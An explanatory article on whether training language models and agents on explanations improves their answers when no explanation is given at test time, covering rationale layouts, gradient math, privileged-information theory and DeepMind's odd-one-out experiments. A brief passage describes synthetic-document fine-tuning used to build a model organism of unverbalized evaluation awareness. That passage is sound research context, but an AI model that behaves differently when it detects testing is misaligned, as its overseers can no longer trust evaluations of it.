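# Training language models on explanations that are absent at inference time

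## What does it mean to train on an explanation and test without it?

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of writing, then on examples of the work they want from it. In the simplest case, an example is a question with its correct answer. A developer can add an explanation to each example that shows why the answer is right by linking the case to a reason or principle. When the finished model is in use (the stage known as inference, or test time), people usually give it only the question. It remains open whether the explanations used in training still make a difference at that point.

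This approach is appealing partly because it can save memory and time. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated that serving a single 175-billion-parameter model takes at least 350 gigabytes of memory, and they trained much smaller models on a large model's explanations instead. Reasoning at test time also slows models down. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) studied models that assign diagnosis codes to German tumour records. Answers took more than 100 times as long in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies.

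The other part concerns behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe safety training at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. No training set can include every situation in which a model might act badly, so they tried teaching the model why some actions are better than others, hoping it would apply those reasons in situations the training set left out.

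### One question in five layouts

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) uses a question about hiring a baseball pitcher: which candidate could probably throw faster, (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder? The correct answer is B, and the explanation is that bodybuilders are typically stronger than nerds, and strength could make a throw faster. An explanation attached to one training example and its answer is called a rationale. If x is the question and its choices, y is the answer and r is the rationale, the three can be used in training in five ways.

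| Layout | Mapping | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | x → y | "B" |
| Rationale-first | x → (r, y) | The point about strength, then "B" |
| Answer-first | x → (y, r) | "B", then the point about strength |
| Separate-target | x → y and x → r | "B" on one request, the point about strength on another |
| Separate document | d, with no x → y pair | An article on why stronger people throw faster |

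Studies use different names for the two orders. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) calls rationale-first training "Reason" and answer-first training "Explain". The table takes its arrow notation from this paper. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls them pre-thinking and post-thinking. Research on explaining models to their users calls them explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes.

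Separate-target training needs a way to specify which output the model should produce. Hsieh and colleagues put one of two short markers before the question, one for the label and one for the rationale, and use only the label marker at test time. They contrast this with an older design that includes the rationale in the input, (x, r) → y, so someone or something has to write a rationale for every new question before the model can answer it.

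In their own example, Jesse's room is 11 feet by 15, she already has 16 square feet of carpet, and the task is to find how much more she needs to cover the floor. The answer alone is (11 × 15) − 16. The rationale also states that area is length times width, a rule that a small model might otherwise need many solved examples to learn.

The separate-document layout drops the question-and-answer format. It usually takes the form of synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written texts that resemble the books, articles and web pages in the original training collection. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a typical recipe. The researchers wrote a description of a fictional world and drew 11 key facts from it. For each fact, they generated 75 types of document, such as a blog post or an academic paper. A language model then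 wrote between one and ten texts for each document idea, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the next token in these texts.

Those documents taught the model facts that would lead it to write a particular marker in its output. They were not meant to justify anything, so they don't count as explanations in the sense used here, which requires a document to give reasons. The pipeline in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) does use documents that give reasons, drawing on earlier work that ties concrete behaviours to the values behind them. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character it wants the model to have), then a small set of ordinary chat transcripts to get the model used to conversation.

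### How the training works

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is a measure of how badly it did. For an example with question x and target tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the usual form, which *SCOTT* (2023) gives for a rationale followed by an answer, is

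L = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

If the model gave the token "B" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.11. After each batch of examples the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss. A rationale of forty tokens brings forty more terms into the sum. (How to keep those terms from swamping the one for the answer is a problem in its own right.)

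When a teacher model writes the targets that a student model trains on, the procedure is called distillation. Wadhwa and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct write rationales for three students of two billion parameters or fewer. The teacher is often given the right answer before it writes the rationale. Chen and colleagues asked theirs to think step by step about why the given answer was correct. Shi and colleagues, who collected 252,507 rationales, also supplied the answers, because human raters scored the resulting rationales higher. A rationale written this way justifies an answer the teacher was given, and it need not resemble the computation by which any model would have found that answer. Sun discusses this gap as a matter of faithfulness.

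### Why the order matters

A language model of the usual kind works from left to right, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole target therefore splits in two, and it splits differently for the two orders:

Rationale-first: P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Answer-first: P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

Chen and colleagues base their argument on this split (their printed objective multiplies the two logarithms, but the log of the whole probability is their sum). In the rationale-first line, the answer depends on r. If the model writes that nerds have the better throwing technique, it will probably answer A. Small models often make such mistakes, and one early in the rationale can make the model get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

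In the answer-first line, the factor for the answer does not contain r. When the model chooses between A and B, the rationale does not exist yet, so the answer is the same whether the model goes on to write the rationale or stops after one token. Similarly, during training, the loss on the token "B" is the same as under label-only training for any fixed set of weights.

The rationale can still affect the answer at test time, but only through the weights. Its tokens contribute to the loss, so training changes the weights to predict them better, and the model uses those same weights to answer the next question. The same is true of separate-target training, where the model produces its two outputs on separate occasions, and of training on documents, if the model later answers without first writing out what the documents taught it.

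In the answer-first and multi-task (separate-target) designs, writing the rationale does not affect the decision. *SCOTT* treats this as a defect and uses rationale-first training instead, because it aims for rationales that bear on the decision. The same property is an advantage for anyone studying what explanations do to a model's weights. Wadhwa and colleagues infer that, because their answer-first students do no written reasoning before the answer, any gain must come through some other mechanism, such as a richer training signal.

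### Three meanings of "absent"

Researchers may mean any of three things when they say an explanation is absent at test time, and which one they mean affects what we can conclude from their results.

The weakest condition is that the prompt contains no explanation. The model receives only the question, but it may write any amount of reasoning before it answers. Many studies of rationale training meet only this condition. In Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, the model trained on rationales writes ten rationales for each test question, each with an answer, and the most frequent answer counts as its reply.

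Kutasov and colleagues removed instructions from the prompt, which is a different kind of removal. They added instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to get better training responses, then deleted them before training on those responses. The student was trained without the instructions but with the explanations they had elicited, which were part of the responses. Extended thinking, Claude's separate channel for reasoning, was off in those chat datasets. These details describe the training examples, but they don't establish how much the trained model writes before it acts in a test.

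In a stricter sense, testing without an explanation means that the visible reply opens with the answer. Models trained to give the answer first, or to give only the label, do this by default. For a small older model such as GPT-2, which has no hidden reasoning channel, checking the visible reply is enough.

Recent models can write hidden reasoning before they reply, so a reply that consists only of the letter B may follow pages of reasoning. The strictest meaning of testing without an explanation therefore rules out all written reasoning, including hidden reasoning. To measure how training affects answers, it is enough that no reasoning comes before the answer, because a rationale written afterwards can't change it. Direct answering means that the model gives its answer at test time before writing any reasoning. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes first and can base its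 answer on.

A model can still reason in its reply when its thinking mode is switched off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used models. They separated replies that contained only an answer from those with text before it, and checked whether that text included a step of inference. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Such inference was least common on yes-or-no questions and more common on multiple choice. The problem is smaller for studies that use multiple-choice tests than for those that use open-ended questions, but researchers still have to check the outputs.

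Across the five models whose thinking could be disabled completely, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies on open-ended tasks from near zero to only roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. A low score under this instruction may reflect missing knowledge or just difficulty with the format. Lei and colleagues also limit their claims to visible text. A model that writes nothing before its answer still computes something, and training on explanations may well have changed that computation.

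### Separating training from test-time reasoning

Whether the model trained with rationales and whether it reasons in writing when tested are separate choices, so there are four combinations. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Answers directly | Reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 70 | unknown |
| Trained with rationales | 73 | 80 |

The training-only effect is the difference in score between a model trained with explanations and one trained without them when both answer directly. Here it is 73 − 70, or 3 points. Letting the model trained with explanations reason before it answers adds 80 − 73, or 7 points. Researchers who compared only the 70 and the 80 might credit the whole 10-point gain to training on explanations, although 7 of those points appear only when the model writes out its reasoning.

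The unknown cell also matters. If the label-only model would score 77 when it reasoned first, written reasoning would add 7 points to either model, regardless of training. If it would still score 70, the rationales taught the other model to reason usefully, but that benefit requires the model to write out its reasoning at test time. For a fair comparison, the two models must also start from the same weights and train on the same questions and answers.

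Zhu and colleagues compare a model trained only on labels, which answers directly, with a model trained on rationales, which reasons before answering. The models therefore differ in both how they were trained and how they answer at test time. The rationale-trained model's accuracy was more than 40% higher on all four mathematics datasets, but lower on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. An error analysis suggests that these losses came mostly from reasoning at test time rather than from damage done by training. In a sample of 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the label-only model got right, Zhu and colleagues attributed 75% of the errors to faulty reasoning written at test time. The comparison does not show how the rationale-trained model would have scored if it had answered directly.

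The diagonal comparison, which changes both the training and the test format, can make helpful training look harmful. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-Chat models of several sizes on Chinese language-understanding tasks and averaged accuracy over five tasks. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained only on labels scored 91.38 when answering directly. A model trained with their best separate-target method scored 91.78 when answering directly, a small gain of 0.40 points from training alone. It scored 88.08 when reasoning first, so the diagonal comparison shows a loss of 3.30 points. At 0.5 billion parameters, training alone gives a larger gain of 3.64 points, but the diagonal comparison shows a loss of 7.89.

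The effect of test-time reasoning also changes with training, so it can't simply be subtracted. Reasoning first improved the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 1.84 points before any of this fine-tuning, but worsened it by 3.70 points after separate-target training.

Often a cell stays empty because the model does not respond in the format being tested. Shi and colleagues give no reasoning-first scores for their label-only and answer-first models, which had learned to output the label first. They also give no direct-answering score for the rationale-first model, since it might not produce an answer without its rationale. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* reports the same problem with newer models, which did not use thinking mode when it was turned on after fine-tuning. A partial remedy for rationale-first models is to train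 away the written reasoning step by step until the model answers directly.

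## How could an explanation the model never writes change its answers?

When a model answers before writing anything else, an explanation from its training can affect the answer only through the weights. This could happen in several ways, and more than one could apply to the same model. Learning to predict explanations might change weights that the model also uses for its answers. It might also steer training towards one rule when the labels fit several. An explanation might show which words in a question matter, or the extra text might keep the model from memorizing its training set. The model might also learn to do the explanation's reasoning internally, without writing it out. These possibilities would lead to different experimental results, so researchers can partly distinguish them.

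### Shared weights

Let θ stand for the shared weights, which the model uses both to answer and to explain. A training step on the explanation loss changes θ by −η∇L_expl. The gradient ∇L_expl lists how fast the explanation loss rises as each weight increases, and η is the effective step size (the learning rate times whatever importance the developer gives to the explanation loss). If the step is small, the label loss changes by about

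ΔL_label ≈ −η (∇L_label · ∇L_expl)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Suppose there are only two shared weights, the label gradient is (1, 0) and η is 0.1.

| Explanation gradient | Dot product | Change in label loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +0.05 |

Both steps lower the explanation loss by the same amount, about 0.125, but one makes the model better at predicting the labels and the other makes it worse. A developer who watched only the explanation loss couldn't tell them apart. Training on an explanation can therefore do harm, and the formula allows this even when the explanation is true. Label-only training already lowers the loss on the training answers, so the formula is more useful when the label gradient is computed on questions outside the training set.

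The same formula applies to any auxiliary task, meaning a task that matters only for its effect on the main one. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, raising θ lowers both losses. At θ = 5, raising it lowers the main loss but increases the auxiliary one. An auxiliary task can therefore help early in training and hinder the main task later.

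Du and colleagues proposed using the auxiliary task's gradient only when it doesn't oppose the main task's. They tested this on image classifiers that learned to recognize two classes at once. With similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, the auxiliary task helped early in training but left final accuracy about the same. With dissimilar classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the gradients mostly opposed each other, and ordinary joint training did worse than training on the main task alone. Their rule eventually corrected this, but it took about 15,000 steps to start blocking the auxiliary task. They warn that a conflict at one step doesn't show that the auxiliary task will slow learning over a whole run.

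Cosine similarity measures how closely the two gradients agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 to 1. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets 0 as no effect on the main task and 1 as a sign that the auxiliary task adds nothing new, so the useful range lies in between. The helpful explanation in the table has a similarity of about 0.45. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) applies the measure to reasoning distillation, but it compares the gradient for the correct token with the gradient for imitating the teacher's predictions, so it doesn't measure whether explanations conflict with labels.

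Training on an explanation also averages the gradient over many tokens. *Skip-Thinking* (2025) argues that only a few tokens carry the core logic of a reasoning step, and that averaging smooths out their contribution. The paper discusses models that write their reasoning at test time, but the averaging is the same for a model that will later answer directly.

If training on explanations changes answers because the two outputs share weights, the effect should depend on how much the answer and the explanation have in common. The training could improve answers on one task and worsen them on another, and it should have no effect on answers if the explanation output used separate weights.

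### Choosing among rules that fit the labels

Suppose in every training question like the one about the baseball pitcher, the stronger person is also listed second and has the longer name. A model could get them all right by choosing the stronger person, the second option or the longer name. More questions of the same kind would never help the model tell which rule is the intended one.

Bayes' theorem shows how an explanation could change the model's answers. Each of the three candidate rules has a prior, which is its probability before any evidence. The labels fit all three rules equally well, so they don't change these probabilities. The explanation that bodybuilders are typically stronger than nerds is much more likely if strength decides the answer, so it raises the probability of the strength rule.

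| Rule | Prior | Likelihood of the explanation | Prior × likelihood | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger person | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Second option | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Longer name | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Now the learner has to say who would throw faster, (A) a weightlifter or (B) a stamp collector. The strength rule gives A and the other two give B. The probability of answering A has gone from 0.2 to 0.8, although the learner writes no explanation.

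The explanation makes no difference on a new question where the stronger person again comes second and has the longer name. If explanations work this way, gains should be small on test questions that resemble the training set and larger out-of-distribution, where the rules give different answers. An explanation about name length should also push the learner towards the name-length rule just as readily. Researchers can check this by explaining the same rewards with different features, as they have done with reinforcement-learning agents.

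This calculation is only an analogy for training, which adjusts one set of weights and keeps no list of rules with a probability for each. It also assumes that a single rule produces both the answer and the explanation. A network might instead learn to pick the longer name and, separately, to write sentences about strength. The explanation would then be equally likely whichever rule produced the answer, so it would not change the rules' probabilities.

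### How many examples can reasoning steps replace?

In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) develop a statistical theory of learning from both answers and reasoning steps. The learner chooses among candidate rules, each of which takes a question and returns reasoning steps and an answer. It discards every rule that fails to reproduce the steps and answers in its training examples, then picks one of those that remain. At test time, only wrong final answers count as errors.

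How quickly the bad rules drop out depends on a quantity they call CoT information. For the correct rule h* and a rival h, it is

I(h*, h) = −log P(h matches both the answer and the steps of h* on a random question)

If the learner can tolerate an error rate of ε, then I(ε) is the smallest value of this quantity among the rules that answer wrongly more often than that. Let |H| be the number of candidate rules and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The number of examples that guarantees success is

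m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With answers alone, ε replaces I(ε). Training on steps can require fewer examples because two rules with nearly the same answers may use very different steps. For example, a hypothetical rule might give a wrong answer on 5% of questions but a wrong answer or a wrong step on 60%. An example with only a label fails to expose the rule 95% of the time, so it takes 90 examples to bring the rule's chance of going undetected below 1%. An example with steps fails to expose it 40% of the time, so six are enough.

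I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so in this theory the steps can't slow learning as long as some candidate rule reproduces all the answers and steps. They don't help when they vary independently of the answers, as in the network that writes about strength but picks the longer name. If every set of steps spelled out the entire rule, one example would be enough to learn it.

It can be better to discard the explanations when no candidate rule fits the steps. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which at least one candidate rule gets every answer right but none ever matches the steps. All rules then look equally bad to a learner that scores answers and steps together, while a learner that ignored the steps would keep its usual guarantee. This case is the statistical counterpart of the harmful gradient.

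In the simulations, the reduction in the number of examples needed varied widely. In one, the learner had to identify a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a few states and then accepts or rejects the string. The label is only yes or no, but the steps list every state the machine visits. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learners would need about 600 times fewer examples, and the simulated learners needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer. Most of the information came from the earlier steps. In the other simulation, each new symbol depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, and the reduction was only five- or sixfold.

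The theory scores only the answer, and its general definition allows a learner that outputs nothing else at test time. But the rules behind its main guarantees return both steps and answer, and in both simulations the answer comes from the steps. A program can run through an automaton's states without printing them, but a language model that answers directly may not be able to do the equivalent, and the theory does not model that limit. Many rationales also justify an answer that the teacher model already had, so they may reveal much less about the correct rule than a complete list of states does.

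### Information about which words matter

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) characterizes explanations as answers to the question of why a data point has its label. These answers often point to a part of the input. For example, a film review may spend 200 words on the cast and the music and be labelled only as negative. An explanation that the plot drags gives the model some evidence about which words in the review to attend to. Enough labelled reviews would eventually provide the same evidence, whereas in the pitcher example labels alone never could.

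*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) revisits a simulation by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that isolates this kind of help. Every example has 50 random features, but the same three always determine the label. A teacher model is given those three, and a student that sees all 50 trains on both the teacher's predictions and the true labels. With 200 training examples, the student reached 97% accuracy, compared with 89% for a model trained only on the labels.

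This benefit depends on the same features mattering across examples. *Gaussian Process Classification with Privileged Information by Soft-to-Hard Labeling Transfer* (2018) reports a similar simulation in which the relevant features were chosen independently for each example. The extra information rarely improved accuracy, because knowing which features mattered in one example didn't help identify those that mattered in another. If explanations help language models in this way, the gains should be largest when training examples are few and the explanations consistently point to the same kinds of evidence. Explanations that point to the wrong words should mislead the model.

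### Learning using privileged information

In statistical learning theory, the idea of a teacher who is present only during training goes back at least to *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009), which introduced learning using privileged information. The teacher can add explanations, comments and comparisons to the training examples, and this information is "privileged" because the learner doesn't have it at test time.

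A learner usually trains on pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y the label. With privileged information x*, it trains on triplets (x, x*, y) but still has to predict y from x alone. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that looks for cancer in biopsy images, where x* is a pathologist's written report on each training image. During surgery there may be no time to wait for a report, so the classifier has to work from the image alone.

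The theory began with support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. When the classes overlap, the method also has to estimate each training example's slack, which is how far the example falls short of the margin. If N numbers describe the boundary, the method has to estimate N + ℓ quantities from only ℓ examples.

If an all-knowing teacher supplied the slacks, the learner would have to estimate only the N numbers. The gap between its error bound and the best achievable error would then shrink in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of training examples. In Vapnik and Izmailov's illustration, the learner would need 320 examples instead of 100,000.

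Real teachers don't know the slacks and can only provide information that might help the learner estimate them, such as a pathologist's remark that a sample is unusual. The learner then fits one function that classifies x and another that predicts the slack from x*. Learning speeds up only if the slack function is easy to learn, and in standard situations the rate returns to 1/√ℓ. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) explains the intuition using easy and hard examples. A learner that can recognize a hard example doesn't have to distort its boundary to fit it. A written explanation could help in this way if it showed that a label was hard to decide.

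Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, outlined conditions under which a related method, Privileged ERM, would learn much faster. But Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in how that work treated capacity, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the capacities of the classifying rules and the slack rules add up, but Sharoni and Sabato constructed two families, each of capacity d, with a combined capacity of 3d. In their corrected analysis, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for ordinary learning unless the privileged side's capacity is similar to or smaller than the ordinary side's. Free text can vary in many ways, so this result gives little support for a general guarantee about written explanations.

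More labels can also make the privileged information redundant. In another simulation that Provodin and colleagues revisited, the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the boundary, before noise affected the label. It raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 examples, but the gain fell to one point with 1,000 examples and disappeared with 2,000. They also tried current methods on four real datasets from fields including e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, and no method beat a model trained without privileged information.

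Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, argue that earlier theory mixed up two questions. One is how much privileged information would help a learner that still had it at test time, which they call its potential. The other is how much of that help remains once the information is removed. Even when the potential is large, none of the help may remain. In an extreme case, the procedure that removes the information returns the same predictor regardless of what the learner learned. They estimated the potential from training data, and the estimate tracked the gains at test time in two small statistical models, neither of them a language model.

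If a language model answers much better with an explanation in its prompt, the explanation has potential, but training on such explanations won't necessarily improve the answers the model gives without them.

### More training text, whatever it means

Explanations also lengthen the training examples, and this alone may help. Even if the extra tokens contain no explanation, predicting forty more of them per example could act as a regularizer, discouraging the model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. It could also simply amount to more training.

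Provodin and colleagues found that effects of this sort can be mistaken for the benefit of privileged information. When they reran published experiments, they could close the gap between models trained with and without that information by training for longer or by replacing the information with a constant. A constant carries no information about any example, so any improvement from using one must come from the design of the model or the training.

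If explanations help language models only by regularizing them, irrelevant text of the same length should help as much as a good explanation. Studies that shuffle the explanations test this directly, and a label-only model trained for longer is another useful control. Regularization would still be a real training-only effect, but it would give developers no reason to collect accurate explanations.

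### Written steps that move into the network

To work out how much more carpet Jesse needs, a model has to multiply 11 by 15 and subtract 16. With a chain of thought, it can write down 165 and use it in the next step. When it answers directly, it has to compute 149 before it writes the first token of the answer. Training on the written steps might help because the model practices producing 165 and might learn to compute it internally when it answers directly.

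If this happens, gains should be largest on problems with intermediate results and smaller on questions like the one about the pitcher, where the explanation supplies a fact instead of a calculation. Researchers might also be able to detect the intermediate result in the model's internal activity before it answers. The benefit should shrink as problems require more sequential steps, because a network has a fixed number of layers.

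Ordinary rationale-first training may not teach the model to combine the two steps internally. Because 165 is always in the model's context when it predicts 149, it can learn to rely on the written number instead. Gradually removing the written steps during training prevents this, and theorists have tried to prove when a model can then get the answer without them.

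## Do agents trained to predict explanations generalize differently?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. The reward alone doesn't identify what earned it. If an agent gets a point for picking up a green triangle, either the color or the shape could be the reason, and an explanation could identify which. Researchers can also give the agent separate outputs for its actions and explanations, which makes it easier than in most language models to distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reasoning written at test time.

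Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) ran a series of these experiments at DeepMind, described in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They define an explanation as a string of words that relates a situation, the agent's behavior and the abstract structure of the task. If an agent turns on an oven, for example, a sentence about the oven heating up for baking is an explanation, but a sentence saying that the oven is silver is not, unless its color matters for the task.

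### The odd-one-out task

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to choose the unique one. In the 2D version, the objects vary in color, shape, texture and position. One object might be the only green one, while the other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. An agent that looked at only three objects could mistake a triangle for the only triangle, so it has to compare all four. The agent earns one point for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one.

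The 2D room is a small grid, and its objects come in 19 colors, 11 shapes and 6 textures. The 3D version has a first-person view, and its objects vary in size instead of shape. The agent often can't see all four objects at once, so it has to compare what it sees with what it remembers.

The agent's network has a visual encoder, which processes the image, and a memory, which combines information over time. Several outputs read from the memory. One chooses actions, another estimates future reward, and a third writes explanations word by word. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper that follows the same approach, gives the combined loss as

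L = L_RL + βL_aux

Here L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, L_aux is the loss for predicting the explanation, and β is the weight on L_aux. Lampinen and colleagues set β to about 0.03 in their main experiments.

The agent never receives the explanation as input, and its action output isn't conditioned on the explanation it predicts, so it needs no explanation at test time. This is a form of separate-target training, so predicting explanations can change the agent's actions only through the weights that the two outputs share.

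The environment generated two kinds of explanation from templates. The agent received a property explanation before the choice, when it was next to an object (or, in 3D, facing one within reach), such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". It received a reward explanation after the choice, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, the explanation listed the features that the chosen object shared with others.

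Only the reward explanations give the reason a choice is right or wrong. The property explanations are descriptions, but Lampinen and colleagues count them as explanations because they describe features relevant to the task.

### What the agents learned

Agents trained with both kinds of explanation chose correctly 91.3% of the time in 2D and 92.7% in 3D. Agents trained without explanations chose correctly 61.9% and 29.5% of the time, and a random choice among the four objects would be right 25% of the time. The agents' scores are averages over five random seeds per condition in 2D and three in 3D. These are few seeds, but the standard deviation across them was never more than 2.2 points, far less than the gaps of 29 and 63 points.

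In 2D, the agents without explanations did better than chance because they had learned the easy features. They could find the object with the unique position and had partly learned color, but they made almost no progress on shape or texture. When position and color were the only features that could matter, they learned as fast as agents with explanations.

When only shape and texture could matter, explanations still sped up learning, but agents without them also made some progress. The easier features therefore seem to have held back learning of the harder ones. This comparison used only two seeds per condition.

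Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents could learn most of these tasks from reward alone with enough data, and they don't claim that the task requires explanations. They also tuned the 3D baseline's learning rate separately, lowering it because performance otherwise fell from chance to below chance. These results measure how much agents learned from a fixed amount of training. Finding out whether explanations change how an agent handles out-of-distribution cases requires a different test.

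### When three rules earn the same reward

In the next experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in color, shape and texture. An agent could earn every reward using any one of the three features, just as a model could answer every question about the baseball pitcher using strength, position or length of name. Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three with explanations that mentioned only color, only shape or only texture.

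At test time, the unique features no longer belonged to the same object. One object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed each feature, averaged over three seeds per condition.

| Feature | Trained without explanations | Trained with explanations of this feature |
|---|---|---|
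| Color | 55.4 | 95.5 |
| Shape | 24.2 | 87.5 |
| Texture | 15.4 | 86.2 |

Agents trained without explanations preferred color, the easiest of the three features to learn. Agents trained with explanations followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned, although all the groups trained under the same reward rule. Regularization or extra training alone would not explain why the three groups came to follow three different features. The result is consistent with the idea that an explanation helps select one rule from several that fit the training data.

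Nothing in the training rewards made shape a better rule than color or texture, so agents would presumably have followed a wrong explanation just as reliably. (A later experiment asked a similar question about language models, with preferences about cheese.)

The design also made the explanations easier to learn from. The correct object was always unique in color, shape and texture, but the combination of these features changed between episodes, so an agent could learn to tell "triangle" from "red". If every triangle had been red, the agent might not have learned the difference from the explanations.

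### Learning to run an experiment

In the hardest task, the agent must find out which one feature (color, shape or texture) earns reward, because it can't observe this directly. The rewarded feature stays the same for all four trials of an episode. In the first three trials no object is unique, but the agent has a magic wand that can change one feature of one object per trial.

If the agent gives one object a new shape, picks it up and earns a point, it can infer that shape matters in this episode. If it earns nothing, it can try color or texture in the next trial. In the last trial the wand no longer works, each feature has a different odd one out, and a correct choice earns ten points. In the harder levels, there may be two red objects and two blue ones. Turning a red object blue then makes the other red object unique, so the agent has to pick up an object it didn't change.

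The explanations in this task also named the feature that mattered, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Agents trained with them scored 96.9% on the easy levels and 90.5% on the hard ones. Agents trained without explanations scored 24.0% and 24.6%, about chance. Each condition had four seeds.

At test time, the agent receives a short instruction to make or find an odd one out, but no explanation. The relevant feature changes between episodes, so the agent can't have memorized it and must have learned how to discover it from its own actions and their rewards.

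During training, however, the explanation effectively labelled a hidden variable. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the same information in a non-linguistic form would probably help too. The wand task is therefore stronger evidence that agents benefit from predicting the relevant cause than that they benefit from predicting it in language.

### What the control experiments rule out

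To test whether predicting any structured text might act as a regularizer, Lampinen and colleagues drew explanations at random from all the possible ones, regardless of the objects in the room. These explanations gave no benefit in any of the three tasks they tried, so the gains can't come just from having more text to predict.

Another control used explanations that could apply to the current room but ignored what the agent was doing. The agent received one on about 10% of steps. In the basic 2D task it eventually did about as well as with ordinary explanations, but it learned much more slowly. In the harder wand tasks it didn't learn at all, so information about the room was not enough there.

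It is less clear that the link to behavior made the difference. The control removed that link, but it also changed the target's timing and made the target noisier, since the agent can't know which of four objects a sentence will describe.

The amount of extra supervision can't account for the benefit of predicting explanations. In 2D, the agents without explanations also had a demanding prediction task, because they had to reconstruct the image they saw, and an image contains far more information than a sentence. They still reached only 61.9%, while agents that predicted explanations and did not reconstruct the image learned well.

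Another control tested whether the agents only needed practice at recognizing colors and shapes. Half of the episodes gave the agent a word such as "red" and rewarded it for choosing the matching object. This hardly improved learning on the odd-one-out task, even when the two tasks had separate action outputs, so it was no substitute for predicting the features during that task.

Giving the agent explanations as input was no better than leaving them out. When the agent also had to predict the explanations it was given, it benefited less from prediction, probably because it could copy them without learning anything about the task. The gains therefore depended on the agent having to produce the explanations itself, and access to them during training was not enough.

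Property and reward explanations also had different effects. In 2D, agents could learn from either kind alone, but they learned faster with both. Property explanations helped more in 3D, perhaps because they showed the agent what to remember about an object it would soon lose sight of. On the hard wand levels, agents learned nothing without reward explanations. The basic tasks are weak evidence for the value of reasons, since descriptions alone could account for much of the benefit. The wand task is more direct evidence, although the tests of single explanation types used only two seeds each.

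The explanation loss dropped well before agents mastered the task, so the network had already learned to represent features and relations that the action output could use. This order fits the idea that the explanation and action outputs share useful representations. It doesn't prove that those representations caused the later success, but the controls leave few other possible causes.

### Using language in training or at test time

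Earlier research on images examined whether a model should base its decisions on a description or only learn to predict one. In *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), Andreas, Klein and Levine gave models four pictures that shared a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had them decide whether a fifth picture showed the same concept. They provided descriptions during training, but not for the concepts in the test.

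In their main method, the model wrote several candidate descriptions at test time, kept the one that best fitted the four pictures, and judged the fifth by that description alone. This resembles a chain of thought. For comparison, they trained another model to predict descriptions as an extra output, which they removed before the test.

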